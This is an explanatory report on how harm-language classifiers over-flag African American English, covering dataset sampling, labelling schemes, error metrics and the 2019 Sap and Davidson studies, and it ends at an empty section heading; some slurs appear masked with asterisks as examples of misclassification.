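# Bias Against Dialect and Minority Speech in Harmful-Language Classifiers

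## How harmful-language classifiers are built and how errors against a dialect are measured

A harmful-language classifier is a model that assigns a text a label or score for hate, offence, abuse or toxicity. Social media companies use these models to hide, remove or rank posts and comments, or to choose which ones a human moderator should read. Since 2019, researchers have found that many of these classifiers flag harmless posts in African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans, more often than harmless posts in other kinds of English. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves, and idioms from other cultures cause similar errors.

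Classifiers can fail a group through over-flagging, which is flagging its harmless speech too often, or under-protection, which is missing abuse aimed at it. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) points out that both can affect the same people. A platform may punish victims of abuse by mistaking a minority's speech for abuse, and it cannot act against the perpetrators if it overlooks abuse against that minority.

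### From a post to a decision

Researchers start building a classifier by collecting posts. Few posts are abusive, so researchers seldom rely on a random sample. Instead, they search for words that often appear in abusive posts, and their choice of words determines which kinds of speech the training data contains.

The developers also have to define what they want to detect. Hate speech usually means an attack on people for belonging to a group, such as a race or a religion. Offensive language is broader and can include profanity and insults that don't attack a group. Toxicity is the loosest of these labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) uses it as an umbrella term for hate speech, abuse and other offensive speech. Datasets also use different categories. A Twitter collection that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017 sorts tweets into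 hate speech, offensive language and neither, while a 2018 collection by Founta and colleagues uses hateful, abusive, spam and normal. A friendly greeting containing a swear word might count as offensive under one scheme and normal under another, so an error rate means little without knowing how the label was defined.

Annotators, often paid crowdworkers, then label the posts, and they may know nothing about who wrote them. Several people usually judge each post (at least three in the 2017 collection, five in the 2018 one), and the researchers combine their votes, commonly by majority. If two out of three annotators call a post offensive, it enters the training data as offensive, with no record of the dissenting vote.

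Training turns these labels into a scoring rule. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber used a deliberately simple method, logistic regression. They cut each tweet into word stems and runs of up to three stems, kept at most 10,000 of these as features, and fitted a weight to each. With two labels, harmful and harmless, the score has this form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x measures how strongly one feature is present in the text, each w is the weight for that feature, and b is a constant. A word that occurs mostly in posts that annotators called offensive gets a positive weight. It then raises the score of every post that contains it, including harmless ones, so the ordinary vocabulary of a dialect can count as evidence of harm. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more complex function but is fitted to the same labels. Sap and colleagues used a neural network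 and report that, in preliminary experiments, their findings held regardless of the classifier.

A text is flagged when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more abuse. A platform can set more than one threshold. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a human reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. Companies also change thresholds when their policies change. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before taking content down.

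Removing a flagged post is only one possible response. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, whose definition of moderation also covers demoting a post, cutting off its advertising income and suspending the account. A flag therefore doesn't always lead to removal, and how often it does is a separate question.

### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and written policies

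Platforms have used trained classifiers for moderation since around 2016, according to Bernard (2025) in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. They still use the older keyword lists too, which block or report any message containing a listed word. Discord, a chat platform, offers community owners ready-made lists of slurs, sexual terms and severe profanity, and lets them add their own. Matching is mechanical, so an entry for "cat" with wildcards on both sides also catches "scathing" and "locate". In its guide for moderators, the company acknowledges that such filters often ignore context, and recommends alerting human moderators instead of blocking messages for words that people may use without malice.

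The newest method is to give a language model the written rules together with the post and ask for a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a written policy. It explains that a conventional classifier is not given the policy and instead infers the rules from examples that people have labelled, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. Wisniak traces many inconsistencies in moderation to this extra step between the rule and the model. A guard model removes the step, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better, and that the guard model needs so much time and computing power that it is hard to run on all content. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that the slower model then examines.

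All three methods were in use in 2026. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, call automation a permanent part of how platforms govern speech. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company is adding more advanced systems to its existing enforcement, and that these can follow slang, regional code words and the language of niche subcultures. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. If Meta is right about slang, they should do better on dialect than a word-weighting classifier. Testing this requires defining which posts are in the dialect and what counts as an error.

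### African American English

African American English (AAE) has its own vocabulary and its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, which linguists have studied at length. Millions of people across the United States speak it. Some African Americans don't speak it, many switch in and out of it, and some of its speakers are not African American.

Some of its best-known rules concern verbs. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, so "she be singing" means that she often sings, not that she is singing now. "Gone" or "gon" marks the future, and "done" marks a completed action. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) gives examples of each from Twitter, including "I be tripping bruh" and "I done laughed so hard that I'm weak". Writers also spell words as they pronounce them, such as "iont" for "I don't" and "sumn" for "something".

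Classifiers can score harmless AAE phrases as toxic, just as outsiders can misread them. In "I saw his ass yesterday", for example, "his ass" means "him". Sap and colleagues entered that sentence and the greeting "Wussup, n*gga!" into Perspective API, a public scoring tool from Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company Alphabet. AAE speakers understand both as non-toxic, but the tool gave them toxicity scores of 95 and 90 per cent, compared with 6 and 7 per cent for their equivalents in general American English. Two phrases only illustrate the problem, so researchers need many posts sorted by dialect to measure how often it occurs.

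### Inferring dialect from words and neighbourhoods

Tweets aren't labeled by dialect, and Twitter users seldom state their race, so researchers usually rely on a model that Blodgett and colleagues built from tweets and census records.

The researchers started from an archive of 16 billion tweets sent in 2013 and kept those with coordinates inside a US census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They dropped retweets, promotional messages and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. For each user, they averaged the shares of non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the block groups the tweets came from.

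The model treats every tweet as a mixture of four vocabularies, one for each census category. It assigns each word to a category, then goes back over the whole collection and revises the assignments, 300 times in all. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the chance that a word belongs to a given category is proportional to the product of two fractions:

(uses of this word in the category ÷ all words in the category) × (other words of the tweet in the category + 10 × neighbourhood share) ÷ (other words of the tweet + 10)

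Suppose a user lives in an area that is half Black, and six of the other eight words in a tweet belong to the African American category. The fraction on the right is then (6 + 5) ÷ (8 + 10), or 0.61. If none of the eight words belonged to that category, it would be 0.28. The researchers chose the number 10, which gives the neighbourhood the weight of ten words in a collection where the average tweet has 9.4. A distinctive word can still outweigh the neighbourhood. In the model, "iont" is about 930 times as likely in the African American vocabulary as outside it. A tweet's final AAE score is the share of its words assigned to the African American category. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) note in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that the score can be high because of the words or because of the neighbourhood. For new tweets, Blodgett and colleagues give all four categories equal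 starting weight, so that only the words affect the score.

To get a clear contrast, researchers keep only text with a score of at least about 80 per cent. They compare it with white-aligned English, which the model links just as strongly to areas with mostly white residents. Blodgett and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues apply the cut-off to users, across all their tweets, while Sap and colleagues apply it to single tweets.

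There is good evidence that the model finds real AAE. Habitual "be" is about 12 times as frequent in the AAE corpus as in the white-aligned one, future "gone" 14 times and completive "done" 9 times. The researchers also used the model to show that some AAE can be lost before any harm classifier runs, when an analysis first discards posts identified as non-English. A popular language-identification program labelled 13.2 per cent of the AAE tweets as non-English, against 7.6 per cent of the white-aligned ones, and nearly all the rejected tweets that the researchers checked were in fact English.

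The model's limits affect everything built on it. It works on single words and does not account for grammar. The three verb constructions are most common in tweets scoring between 70 and 80 per cent and become rarer above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter. The usual cut-off on single tweets therefore excludes the range where AAE grammar is most common. The model's vocabulary also overlaps with profanity. For example, it strongly associates the spellings "axx" and "bxtch" with African American neighbourhoods. A tweet containing such a word may score high for both AAE and offence because of that one word.

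The score is also a poor guide to a writer's race. Sap and colleagues compared it with the race that Twitter users had reported in a survey and found a correlation of only r = 0.21, which means that one accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. Some mismatch is expected, since a Black user may write many tweets that contain no AAE. A gap measured with this model is therefore evidence about a vocabulary and, fairly reliably, about a dialect, but it is much weaker evidence about Black users as a group.

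### Counting the errors

Researchers can measure two kinds of error once they have sorted texts by dialect and judged which are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts the classifier flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts it does not flag. The invented figures below are for a classifier run on 1,000 texts from each group.

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
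| Harmless texts | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Harmful texts | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful texts missed | 20 | 80 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |

The classifier makes 100 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is the same for both. Yet a harmless text in AAE is four times as likely to be flagged, while abuse in white-aligned English is four times as likely to be missed. Real classifiers can be even more lopsided. One that Sap and colleagues tested was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones, yet its false positive rate was far higher on the AAE tweets. The table sorts texts by the author's dialect, but abuse aimed at Black people may be in any dialect, so measuring under-protection requires a second count, sorted by target.

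Kayyali warns that a platform can call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several measures. Averages over all users need the same caution. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports Meta's statement that its latest systems make on average 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 per cent more violations, as well as employees' complaints that the systems often miss nuance. Both could be true, because Meta's average could hold even if errors rose on a particular dialect.

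Researchers often report AUC, which avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. AUC computed separately for each dialect can fail to show any bias against one of them. For example, harmless AAE texts might all score 0.6 and harmful ones 0.9, while harmless white-aligned texts all score 0.2 and harmful ones 0.5. AUC would be 1 for both dialects, but a shared threshold of 0.55 would flag every harmless AAE text and miss every harmful white-aligned one.

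All these measures depend on someone having decided which texts are harmful, and annotators disagree. The standard gauge of their agreement is kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone, pairs of workers gave the same answer 76 per cent of the time, for a kappa of 0.48. When asked whether the tweets offended them personally, they agreed 74 per cent of the time, but kappa fell to 0.30. These figures imply chance agreement of about 54 per cent for the first question and 63 per cent for the second. Chance agreement rises when one answer dominates, so the raw percentage overstates how well workers agree.

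Labels can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because annotators may all misread a phrase in the same way. If those labels are used for both training and testing, a classifier that repeats the misreading is scored as correct, and the measured false positive rate comes out too low. To compare dialects without relying on such labels, Davidson and colleagues measure only the share of each group's tweets that a classifier flags. They have to assume that AAE tweets are not in fact abusive more often. Sap and colleagues make the same assumption when they compare flag rates, and say that checking it would take a deep understanding of the social norms around profanity and toxic speech.

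## Twitter datasets collected by keyword

Much of the evidence on dialect bias comes from classifiers trained on three collections of tweets, released between 2016 and 2018 and reused ever since. All three teams searched for particular words, though to different degrees. In the 2017 collection especially, the search brought in a lot of casual AAE, most of which was labeled harmful.

### The case for searching

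Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) estimates that between 0.1 and 3 per cent of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29 per cent were hateful, on average across eight languages. At that rate, a team would have to label about 490,000 random tweets to find 1,430 hateful ones, the number in the 2017 collection. With three annotators per tweet, that is nearly 1.5 million judgements. The 2017 team found that many in about 25,000 tweets by searching for listed words.

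Keyword search can also improve the quality of a dataset. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, point out that it returns harmless tweets containing the same words as the hateful ones. "Muslims" was among the most frequent words in the tweets they labeled racist, but it also appeared in a tweet arguing that banning Muslims from entering a country solves nothing. Without such examples, a classifier will learn to label any tweet containing the word as hateful. Keyword search helps in this way only if it returns enough of the harmless uses.

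Most dataset builders have found this argument persuasive. *Web(er) of Hate*, a 2025 survey of hate speech datasets, lists more than 50 collected by keyword.

### Three collections

Waseem and Hovy first searched manually for common slurs and noted which terms recurred in hateful tweets. They settled on 17 queries. One was a racial slur, but most were topics or slogans, such as "islam terrorism", "feminazi", "notallmen", "race card" and "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. Over two months the queries returned 136,052 tweets. Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither, using a list of eleven criteria, and an outside annotator reviewed their labels.

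*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) used a much longer list from Hatebase, a website where people record words and phrases they regard as hate speech. The team searched Twitter for these terms and found 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. They then took a random sample of 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. The team told the crowdworkers who labelled the sample that a word, however offensive, did not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

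Founta and colleagues wanted a dataset closer to ordinary Twitter. They recorded 32 million tweets from the platform's public stream over eleven days in 2017 and removed spam, retweets and tweets in other languages. They sent 80,000 tweets for labelling, seven-eighths of them chosen at random from the rest. The other eighth was a "boosted" sample of tweets that scored as strongly negative in an automatic analysis of tone and contained at least one word from Hatebase or a dictionary of swear words. They said they needed the boosted sample because the random part alone contained too little abuse to be useful.

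In the larger file that the team later released, 27 per cent of the tweets are abusive, whereas only 11 per cent of the judgements in the paper were "abusive". The paper mentions a plan to add more boosted tweets, which may explain part of the difference, so the released file may be less random than the paper's description suggests. In *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) also found 8,045 duplicates in the file and removed them.

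The table gives the counts in the copies that Sap and colleagues analysed. The counts for the first two collections differ only slightly from those in the original papers. The counts for the third are those of the larger released file, which includes duplicates. The last column gives the correlation between a tweet's AAE score and its membership of the class. A positive correlation means that tweets in the class tend to have higher AAE scores than the rest of the collection.

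| Collection | Class | Tweets | Share | Correlation with AAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 1,976 | 12% | −0.117 |
| | Sexism | 3,430 | 20% | 0.168 |
| | Neither | 11,501 | 68% | −0.064 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech | 1,430 | 6% | −0.057 |
| | Offensive | 19,190 | 77% | 0.420 |
| | Neither | 4,163 | 17% | −0.414 |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 4,965 | 5% | 0.141 |
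| | Abusive | 27,150 | 27% | 0.355 |
| | Spam | 14,030 | 14% | −0.102 |
| | Normal | 53,851 | 54% | −0.307 |

### How a search list becomes a dialect penalty

Collecting tweets by keyword can make a harmless word look offensive in the training data. Suppose a word that is common in a dialect occurs in 1,000 tweets. Fifty of them also contain an insult from the search list, and 45 of those 50 are offensive. The other 950 are harmless, so 4.5 per cent of all tweets with the word are offensive. But the search returns only the 50 tweets that contain the insult, so in the training data 90 per cent of tweets with the word are offensive.

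A classifier that counts words turns this rate into a weight. Among the collected tweets with the word, the odds of offence are 9 to 1. Suppose that 20 per cent of the collected tweets without the word are offensive, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the word is the only feature, its weight in a logistic regression is the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds:

w = ln(9 ÷ 0.25) = ln 36 ≈ 3.6

The constant b is ln 0.25, or about −1.4. A tweet without the word scores 0.2 and a tweet with it scores 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag all 1,000 tweets, 955 of them harmless. Testing it on other tweets from the same collection would not reveal the fault, because it would be right about nine in ten of those containing the word. If the classifier were trained on a random sample from a platform where 4.5 per cent of all tweets are offensive, the word's weight would be zero.

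Real classifiers also have a feature for the insult, and fitting can give the weight to the insult instead if it occurs in many other tweets. The insult seldom gets all of the weight, because common fitting methods discourage large weights and so tend to spread them over words that occur together. Also, when every tweet in a collection contains a listed term, the presence of one no longer separates harmful tweets from harmless ones, so the surrounding words count for more.

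A keyword can also make a classifier rate a tweet as less hateful. Hatebase includes "charlie", "bird" and "yankees", which are nearly always innocent. Sap and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on the 2017 collection gave these words negative weights.

Keyword searches over-sample dialects in which the search terms are more common. In their 2019 study, Davidson and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2017 collection, found "n\*gga" in about 2.25 per cent of AAE tweets and 0.15 per cent of white-aligned ones. A search for that word is therefore 15 times as likely to pick up an AAE tweet as a white-aligned one. For "b\*tch" the figures were 1.7 and 0.5 per cent. A few terms on the long 2017 list were far more common on Twitter than the rest, and some of these were everyday words for AAE speakers. Davidson and colleagues conclude that AAE was over-sampled as a result.

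A typical tweet in the first rows of *hate speech offensive*, Hugging Face's public copy of the 2017 collection, is gossip about the rapper Tyga. It begins "boy dats cold" and uses a sexist word for a woman, and all three annotators voted "offensive". The label is defensible, but a classifier trained on it can also learn to associate "dats", "dwn" and "dat", which are just spellings, with offensiveness.

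Founta and colleagues drew most of their tweets at random, but the correlation between AAE and the "abusive" label is still 0.355, not far below the 0.420 for "offensive" in the 2017 set. Kim and colleagues estimated that a tweet in the Founta collection with AAE features was up to 3.7 times as likely to be labelled "abusive", and that features associated with African American men raised the likelihood of "hateful" by up to 77 per cent. They inferred gender and party from the wording with models that were right only about 70 per cent of the time, and they warn that the 77 per cent figure could be sensitive to such errors. It is hard to explain a figure as large as 3.7 by these errors, but it is still an association and does not separate the effect of sampling from that of the annotators' judgements.

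### Hate and offence

The 2017 team added the "offensive" class because earlier researchers had often counted any use of a slur as hate speech. They gave examples of people who use slurs without hatred: African Americans using "n\*gga" in everyday conversation, fans quoting rap lyrics, and teenagers shouting homophobic slurs while playing video games. They argued that without a separate class, a classifier would mistake many of these people for hate speakers.

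In the 2017 collection, AAE has a correlation of 0.42 with "offensive" but −0.057 with "hate speech", which is close to zero. If a developer merges the two classes into one called "harmful", that class contains every tweet not labeled "neither". Its correlation with AAE is therefore the correlation for "neither" with the sign reversed, or 0.414. The merger replaces a hate speech category that has almost no link to the dialect with a category that has a strong one. A platform that keeps the classes separate but removes posts from both has the same problem.

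To compare six datasets, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, reduced all their labels to "abuse" and "no abuse". Founta and colleagues merged labels earlier, during trial rounds of annotation. Their crowdworkers kept confusing "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", so the team combined all three into "abusive" and kept "hateful" separate. Agreement improved, but the original definition of "abusive" covered rude language with profanity that can "show intense emotion", which would include someone swearing with delight.

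Labeling hate speech separately doesn't fully protect AAE. In the Founta collection, the "hateful" label correlates with AAE at 0.141, but the correlation fell to 0.047 when Sap and colleagues left out tweets containing "n\*gga" or its plural. They repeated the exercise for every word in the vocabulary, and almost all the other correlations remained. Classifiers trained on the 2017 collection also assign "hate speech" to AAE tweets more often than to white-aligned ones, even though that label has a near-zero correlation with AAE in the collection.

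Waseem and others objected to the "offensive" class itself in 2018, arguing that "n\*gga" should never count as offensive because so many AAE speakers use it. Davidson and colleagues agreed in 2019 that African Americans should not be penalised for using the word, but replied that the critique leaves open what to do when a white user says it to a Black user. A label based on the text alone can't settle that case, because it doesn't take into account who is speaking to whom.

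The distinction also harms the targets of abuse. The 2017 classifier mislabelled almost 40 per cent of the hate speech, usually placing it in a milder class. It was good at detecting common kinds of hate that contain slurs, particularly anti-Black racism and homophobia, but poor at detecting kinds that were rare in the collection, such as a call to deport Chinese people from Los Angeles, which it missed. A platform that acted only on posts labelled "hate speech" would leave many such posts up. If it also acted on posts labelled "offensive", it would catch more of them but would again penalise AAE.

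### Topics and authors

Wiegand and colleagues showed how much a search list can distort what a classifier detects. They trained the same classifier on each of six datasets and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are abusive with the share of abusive posts that it flags, on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores were generally lower on datasets where the abuse was mostly implicit, meaning that it contained no abusive words. The Waseem and Hovy collection was the exception. Only 44 per cent of its abusive tweets contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, yet the classifier scored 80.5 on it, against 71.8 and 70.4 on two comparable datasets.

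The score was high partly because of how the collection covers sport. It contains many sexist tweets about women as football commentators and few harmless tweets about football. When the researchers ranked words by how strongly they were associated with abuse, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". They then collected 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". The classifier flagged 70 per cent of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5 per cent were.

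Removing 25 topic words from the data cut the F1 score from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead cut it to 76.3. Among the search terms, "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones.

A few accounts also skewed the collection. One wrote 99 per cent of the racist tweets, and two wrote more than 70 per cent of the sexist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising three people's style and favourite subjects, which does little to help it find racism elsewhere. Most of the racism in the collection is anti-Muslim. Although the racial slur for Black people was one of the 17 search terms, Davidson and colleagues found it in only 4 tweets when they examined this collection and a later relabelling of it. A classifier trained on this data therefore gives Black users little protection. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the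 slur's rarity is why classifiers trained on the two sets predicted racism in so few tweets.

Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing a classifier on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Their classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy collection scored only 53 to 62 on the other five datasets, while one trained on the Founta collection scored 84.7 on a set of Wikipedia comments. The words most closely tied to abuse in the Founta collection were mostly abusive, which the researchers took as a good sign, but "niggas" was second on that list and "nigga" fifth. Neither a check for topic bias nor a test on a second dataset is designed to detect a penalty on a dialect. The check treats these two words as abusive vocabulary, and the test will also miss the problem if the second dataset's annotators gave them the same label.

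### Sampling since then

The simplest fix is to add random posts containing the affected words. In the invented example, adding 200 of the 950 tweets without the insult would lower the apparent rate of offence from 90 per cent to 18 per cent (45 in 250). Wiegand and colleagues suggest doing this for words like "football" and also limiting the number of posts per author. Adding posts works when the affected words are few and easy to spot, but a dialect has hundreds of them, and picking them out requires knowing the dialect. The harmless examples can also be skewed. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found that those in a Wikipedia dataset leaned towards topics specific to that site.

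Another approach keeps the keyword list but limits how many posts each term contributes. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, took at most 20 YouTube comments per keyword in India, Kenya and Nigeria, using lists that local reviewers had checked. This limit would have stopped a few very common terms from filling the 2017 collection. The team also drew an equally large random sample, which shows the effect of the list. About 66 per cent of the keyword sample concerned gender, compared with 24 to 35 per cent of the random samples. Of the gender-related comments on which annotators agreed, 46 per cent were negative in the full dataset but only 18 per cent in the random part. Even with a carefully checked list, keyword sampling made talk about gender look much more hostile than it usually is.

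Some researchers now use a language model to select what to label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, used a small Llama model to screen 77,603 YouTube comments. The researchers avoided keywords because keyword searches find mainly explicit abuse and skew the data towards the chosen terms. The model marked 16.8 per cent as sexist, and the researchers over-sampled these until they made up 41.9 per cent of the comments for annotation. Annotators never saw the model's labels, so they could correct its mistakes. Still, if a model flagged a dialect too often, that dialect would be over-sampled, much as it is with a word list.

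Researchers can also write the examples themselves or generate them with a language model, sometimes to fool an existing classifier. They can then pair every harmful use of a phrase with a harmless one, which a search can't guarantee. But a classifier's results on such examples may not predict how well it performs on real posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested public models on academic datasets, on 240,000 random tweets and on HateCheck, a set of test cases for known weaknesses in hate speech detection. Average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful posts above the others, was 87.2 per cent on HateCheck, 40 per cent on the academic datasets and 9.4 per cent on the random tweets.

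The confusion between hate and offence was a main reason for the low figure. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample of 20,000. Tonneau and colleagues' 2026 study found the same problem in a larger sample, where offensive tweets made up 38 per cent of the highest-scoring 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used only a prompt and no keyword-built training set, found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged many harmless ones. Both studies sort tweets by language and country, so they don't show how many of the wrongly flagged tweets were in AAE.

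## Tests of classifiers on African American English

Measuring a dialect penalty requires tweets labeled for both dialect and harm. Two research teams presented such tests at the same conference in 2019. Both trained classifiers on existing collections of tweets and used Blodgett and colleagues' model to separate AAE from white-aligned English. Their classifiers flagged AAE more often, in several cases more than twice as often. The main objection to these results is that AAE tweets may simply contain more swear words.

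### Errors on labelled tweets

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on the 2017 collection and another on the Founta collection, holding back 15 per cent of each collection for testing. For each dialect, they compared the classifiers' labels with the annotators'. Each figure below is a share of the tweets to which annotators had given a different label.

| Collection | Label the classifier gave by mistake | AAE | White-aligned English |
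|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| | Normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The 2017 classifier labelled as offensive 46.3 per cent of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, about five times the rate for white-aligned tweets. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3 per cent) than on white-aligned ones (87.5 per cent). This was possible because annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive. Wrong "offensive" labels account for about 3.9 points of the classifier's 5.7 per cent error rate on AAE tweets. Since 3.9 is 46.3 per cent of roughly 8, only about 8 per cent of the AAE tweets had a label other than "offensive". A program that labelled every AAE tweet offensive would therefore have been right about 92 per cent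 of the time.

The 46.3 per cent therefore rests on at most 300 tweets, or 8 per cent of a test set of about 3,700. Some of those tweets were labelled "hate speech", a label that covers 6 per cent of the whole collection and could account for much of the 8 per cent. The 46.3 per cent figure shows how readily the classifier labels AAE offensive, but it is not a clean false positive rate for harmless tweets. The Founta collection has many more normal tweets, so its 26.0 per cent is probably closer to that rate.

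Both classifiers made the opposite error, missing harmful tweets, more often in white-aligned English than in AAE. The 2017 classifier labelled 7.9 per cent of the harmful white-aligned tweets "neither", compared with 1.1 per cent of the harmful AAE tweets. The gap looks wider in the Founta collection, at 30.5 against 4.2 per cent, but those figures include spam that the classifier labelled as normal, so they overstate how much abuse it missed. A platform that used either classifier would probably leave up more of the abuse written in white-aligned English, though the test doesn't show whom that abuse targeted.

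Sap and colleagues next ran both classifiers on 56 million tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' archive, which had not been selected for abusive content. The 2017 classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7 per cent of being "offensive", compared with 18.5 per cent for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's average probabilities for "abusive" were 24.6 and 11.4 per cent. These tweets have no harm labels, so the comparison depends on the researchers' assumption that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

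Another test in the study used self-reported race instead of the dialect model. It covered 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey, including 3,184 white and 374 African American users. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0 per cent for African American users and 13.5 per cent for white users. For "abusive", the averages were 10.8 and 7.4 per cent. Both ratios are about 1.5 to 1, smaller than those between dialects, as one would expect if many African American users tweet mostly in other kinds of English. This is the study's best evidence that the classifiers penalize Black users, though it too assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic.

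Testing a classifier only on the collection it was trained on can also miss a gap between dialects. When Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, it wrongly labelled 2.8 per cent of the AAE tweets in that collection and 2.7 per cent of the white-aligned ones as sexist. On the 56 million tweets, however, it gave AAE an average "sexism" probability of 17.5 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent for white-aligned English. The researchers advise caution with this result because a handful of accounts wrote most of the abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection.

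### Flag rates across five datasets

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the problem was limited to one or two datasets by training a classifier on each of five. Three were the collections already described. The fourth was a 2016 set of 6,909 tweets from Waseem and Hovy's search, which Waseem had asked feminist and anti-racism activists to label. The fifth was a 2017 set of 20,360 tweets that Golbeck and colleagues had labeled as harassment or not.

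They compared 1.1 million tweets by users who wrote mostly AAE with 14.5 million by users who wrote mostly white-aligned English. From each group they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets and averaged the share that each classifier put in each class. The ratio in the table is the AAE share divided by the white-aligned share, so a ratio of 2 means the classifier applied the label to AAE tweets twice as often. The last two columns give the same ratio for tweets that contain a particular word.

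| Training data | Class | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio | Ratio with "n\*gga" | Ratio with "b\*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| | Racism and sexism | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
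| 2017 collection | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

Across all tweets, the classifiers applied eight of the ten labels to AAE more often. The highest ratios come from the 2017 collection, in which AAE was over-sampled. The classifier trained on Golbeck and colleagues' data had a much lower ratio, but it detected only 19 per cent of the harassment in its own test data.

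Racism is the only label that the classifiers did not apply more often to AAE than to white-aligned English. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets applied it to AAE half as often, and the one trained on Waseem's applied it equally often to both. Davidson and colleagues had expected more racism in white-aligned tweets, since white users often target African Americans. But the classifiers labeled at most three tweets per thousand as racist, and such low rates are little evidence of how either would treat racism against Black people.

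The millions of comparison tweets have no harm labels, so this study measures how often tweets were flagged but not how often the flags were wrong, and some were presumably correct. The study's strength is its breadth, since its five datasets came from four separate collections of tweets and were labeled by annotators ranging from crowdworkers to activists. The classifier trained on each dataset still applied at least one harmful label to AAE more often.

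### Race and gender together

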